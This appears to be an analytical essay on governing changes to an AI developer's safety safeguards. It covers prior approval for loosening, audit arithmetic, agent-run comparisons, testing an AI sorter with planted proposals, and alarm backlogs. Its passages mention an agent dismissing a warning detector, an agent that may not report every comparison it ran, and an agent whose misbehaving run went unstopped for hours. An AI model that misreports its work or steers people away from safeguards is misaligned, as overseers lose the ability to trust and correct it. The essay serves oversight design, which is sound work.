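The developer might drop the biologists' test for small models in March, for coding models in June and for everything else in September. Each step looks modest, but the three would count as one change under the EU's ban on splitting a bank's model changes and the EBA's draft method for recognising a split, because they are of the same nature.

Unrelated loosenings can add up too, so the developer keeps a running total of them. The NRC uses a running total for one calculation, the peak temperature that a reactor's fuel cladding would reach in an accident. Under the rule in the eCFR, changes and errors in the calculation count as significant once the temperature shifts they cause, added up regardless of direction, exceed 50 °F. If one correction raises the figure by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the net effect is zero but the total is 60 °F, which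 is significant.

AI safeguards have no common unit like degrees, so the developer would have to count the changes that loosen them. After every fifth loosening, or once a year if that comes sooner, the reviewers compare the whole register with the version they accepted at the last full review. Tightening a safeguard does not reduce the count. The number five is arbitrary, and the count treats a trivial loosening like a serious one. But the count is hard to manipulate if the developer obeys the ban on splitting changes.

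### A thousand findings a month

Requiring approval for the findings themselves would look more cautious, because nobody could use a mistaken result until a person had read it. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 monthly findings would loosen a safeguard if someone acted on them. An AI system screens all 1,000, catches 95 per cent of those 40 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
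|---|---|---|---|
| Would loosen a safeguard | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Would not | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

People have to read 86 findings a month, and more than half are false alarms. Two loosening findings still get through. At two days each, the reading takes 172 working days a month, enough work for between eight and nine full-time reviewers.

To catch the two that slip through, the developer could audit a random 5 per cent of the unflagged findings, about 46 a month. NRC inspectors used to do something similar. In NRC's 2006 inspection procedure, the minimum sample for a plant with two reactors was six evaluations and 12 changes that the operator had decided needed none. The developer's audit would find

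2 × 0.05 = 0.1

slips a month, or one every ten months. By then about 20 would have got through, so each slip the audit found would stand for 19 that it missed.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC May I?*, an undated post by an advocacy group, applies this reasoning to 50.59. It estimates that inspectors check under 1 per cent of evaluations, so each violation they find may represent 99 others. The 2009 inspection at San Onofre suggests that this figure is closer to the share they check of changes that operators screen out as not needing an evaluation.

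An audit is better at revealing a broken screen than at finding rare slips. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 5 per cent of items are faulty, 45 random checks give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. Only about 0.2 per cent of the developer's unflagged findings are slips, so a 90 per cent chance of finding one would take about 1,050 checks, or 23 months. But if the screen deteriorated and caught only half of the loosening findings, it would miss 20 each month, and the audit would find about one of those.

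All this assumes the auditors recognise every slip they read. If they recognised half, they would find one every 20 months. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models how people lose their checking skills when machines do most of the checking. In its illustration, an organisation with a very informative automated checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average, but 78.5 per cent when the checker fails after a long spell of working well. These numbers come from a model, not from observation, but they show how an organisation can miss few errors on average and still miss most of them when its checker fails.

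When approval is required only to loosen a safeguard, the reviewers' workload depends on how many such changes people propose. If there are six a month, the reviewers can spend ten days on each, including the replication, and use 60 working days instead of 172. A finding that the screening system would have missed no longer gets around the rule, because anyone who relies on it still has to ask for the safeguard to change.

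Proposed changes are also easier to sort than findings, because whether a finding would loosen anything depends on what people later do with it. A finding that two hazard tests usually agree has no effect on safety until someone proposes to drop one of the tests, and three findings that look harmless separately may together support dropping it. With the register open, a sorter can usually tell whether a proposed change affects one of its entries.

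The gate does not cover safeguards that do not exist yet. The agent in the Kirgis study that wrongly gave up on a type of warning detector could have persuaded a developer not to build one, and no entry on the register would have changed. The developer could keep a small audit of findings to catch such cases.

### Sixty agreements out of sixty

In one of the six proposals, an agent concludes that an automated test that takes an hour can replace the biologists' test. The agent compared the two tests on 60 models, and they gave the same pass or fail result for every model. The replacement would remove a registered safeguard, so the sorter sends the proposal to prior approval.

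If the tests in fact disagree on a share *d* of models, the chance of 60 agreements in a row is

(1 − *d*)⁶⁰.

| True share of disagreements | Chance of 60 agreements | Disagreements expected in 40 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 0.4 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 2 |
| 10% | 0.2% | 4 |

The result all but rules out a disagreement rate of 10 per cent, but by the usual 95 per cent standard it can't rule out a rate as high as about 5 per cent. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit.) At that rate the tests would disagree on two of the developer's 40 models a year. If the automated test passed both and the biologists would have failed them, two hazardous models a year would get through.

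That figure assumes that the biologists are right whenever the tests disagree, that the agent reported every comparison it ran, and that the 60 models resemble the next 40 and are independent of one another. If 20 of them were versions of the same model, there would be less evidence and the limit should be higher than 5 per cent. Some disagreements might also be false alarms by the automated test, which would waste time but release nothing dangerous. Under these assumptions, two a year is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

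A reader who knows the subject would ask how many of the 60 models were hazardous. If none were, an automated test that passed everything would have agreed with the biologists every time. If three were, the automated test has shown only that it can catch three out of three, and it could still miss as many as 63 per cent of hazardous models, since

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

The reviewers should therefore refuse the proposal as it stands and ask for a different experiment. The agent could run the automated test on 60 models that the biologists have already failed, or on small models that the developer has trained to be hazardous. If the test caught all 60, it would probably miss no more than 5 per cent of hazardous models. With about two hazardous models a year among the 40, that would mean at most about one wrong pass in ten years. The small models might be easier to catch than real ones, so after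 approving the change the reviewers could have the biologists keep testing a random quarter of new models for a year.

Now suppose that another agent reports the opposite, that the automated test misses a hazard. It describes a model that passes the test but gives working instructions for a poison when the user asks in Portuguese. A biologist can read and judge the conversation within an hour. One such case shows that the test can miss a hazard, however many times it has agreed with the biologists before. If some product still relies on the automated test alone, the developer can add the biologists' test that day, tell the reviewers and set a review date. If the instructions turn out not to work, the developer has lost some of its biologists' time.

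The difference would be smaller if the alarming finding were vaguer. For example, an agent might argue from a pattern of slightly odd answers that the automated test is probably missing something. That finding might not meet the evidence bar, and checking it could take as long as checking the 60 comparisons.

### Without an outside regulator

In most of the precedents, a body outside the company can refuse a change that would reduce safety. At an AI developer, the reviewers would be colleagues of the people requesting the change, as they were when Williams approved the valves at its Geismar plant.

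This is the most serious objection, and the rule does not overcome it. The rule can make the company's decisions easier for an outsider to check later, because the register records which safeguards existed, who asked to drop one and on what evidence. That helps only if outsiders can see the register. Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent independent assessment, the most extensive so far, in which most of the decisive evidence was redacted and a planned check on the computing power devoted to safety was dropped midway. They want a US government task force to set a standard for what companies must disclose, including which decisions the companies reserve for people.

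Evaluators embedded in a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, could read proposals to loosen safeguards as they arrive. The invented developer would have about six a month, few enough for a small team to read. The evaluators would add much more if they could refuse a proposal. If they can't, the developer could borrow the ECB's floor and keep part of a safeguard running until an outsider has looked at the evidence, just as the biologists go on testing a quarter of new models.

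### Pressure on the sorter

The sorter's employer gains when a change avoids review. If the biologists' test costs $50,000 a model, or $2 million a year, each month's delay in dropping it costs about $167,000, and the sorter will hear about that. Waiting for people already slows the work. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters of "an incredible feeling of urgency", Axios reported. OpenAI's pause shows that a company can resist such pressure, but it followed a public disaster, and a sorter has to resist the pressure in routine decisions.

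The developer can at least measure how well the sorter works. American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays to see how often they notice, and Pistillo and colleagues suggest similar tests with flaws planted in AI agents' work. To test the sorter, the developer would plant proposals that look like tightening changes but weaken a safeguard, such as a new filter that switches off an older one. The sorter's miss rate is the share of these proposals that it sends down the fast route.

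The arithmetic of the 60 comparisons applies to the sorter too. If it catches all of 20 planted proposals, it could still be missing up to 14 per cent of real ones, and it would have to catch all of 60 to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. The result will also overstate the sorter's accuracy, because people take more care when they suspect a test. Knowing that the sorter is good doesn't help a company that ignores it. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can reject the advice of their Safety Advisory Group. A sorter's decision would need to bind managers until someone senior overruled it in writing.

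### A flood of alarms

Agents can raise flags faster than people can review them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident producing 5,000 flags would take years to clear at Anthropic's present rate of about 50 human reviews a week (100 weeks at exactly 50). They acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency.

Under the constructed rule, a backlog of loosening proposals does less damage than a backlog of tightening notices. While loosening proposals wait, the safeguards stay in place and the company bears the delay. Tired reviewers may begin to approve proposals without reading them, but the planted proposals should reveal this. While tightening notices wait, the new safeguards are already working, so a real hazard has at least some protection. But a developer might respond to a serious hazard with a weak new filter and think the problem was solved, and nobody would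 correct it until reviewers reached that notice. Reviewers should therefore read notices in order of possible harm rather than arrival.

Even a quick review may be too slow when an agent is already misbehaving. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Pausing a run is a tightening change, so the rule would allow the monitor to do it without prior approval.

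False alarms are a separate problem. If 100 of the 1,000 monthly findings called for an extra precaution and a tenth of those 100 were wrong, the developer could add ten needless safeguards a month. The evidence bar would stop some of these, and raising it would stop more, but a higher bar would also give a reluctant company an excuse not to act.

### Safeguards that pile up

The rule makes adding a safeguard easy and removing one hard, so the register will tend to grow. If a register starts with 100 entries, and each month the developer adds ten and the reviewers approve the removal of two, it will have 292 entries after two years. Some will slow down useful work, including safety research, and staff will give each one less attention, as doctors do with long drug labels.

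The trial period reduces this growth. If the developer withdraws seven in ten of the new safeguards at the end of their six-month trials, the register has 166 entries after two years, 60 of them still on trial. If nobody makes these decisions at the review dates, every safeguard stays and the register grows as before, although the overdue entries would appear at the top of the reviewers' list.

Permanent safeguards need a different remedy because, as with doubtful warnings on old generic drugs, nobody may have a reason to show that one is unnecessary. The developer could reserve a fixed share of the reviewers' time, say a fifth, for the most burdensome entries, and have agents test whether those entries still make a difference. Each resulting proposal would be replicated and read by a human, like any other.
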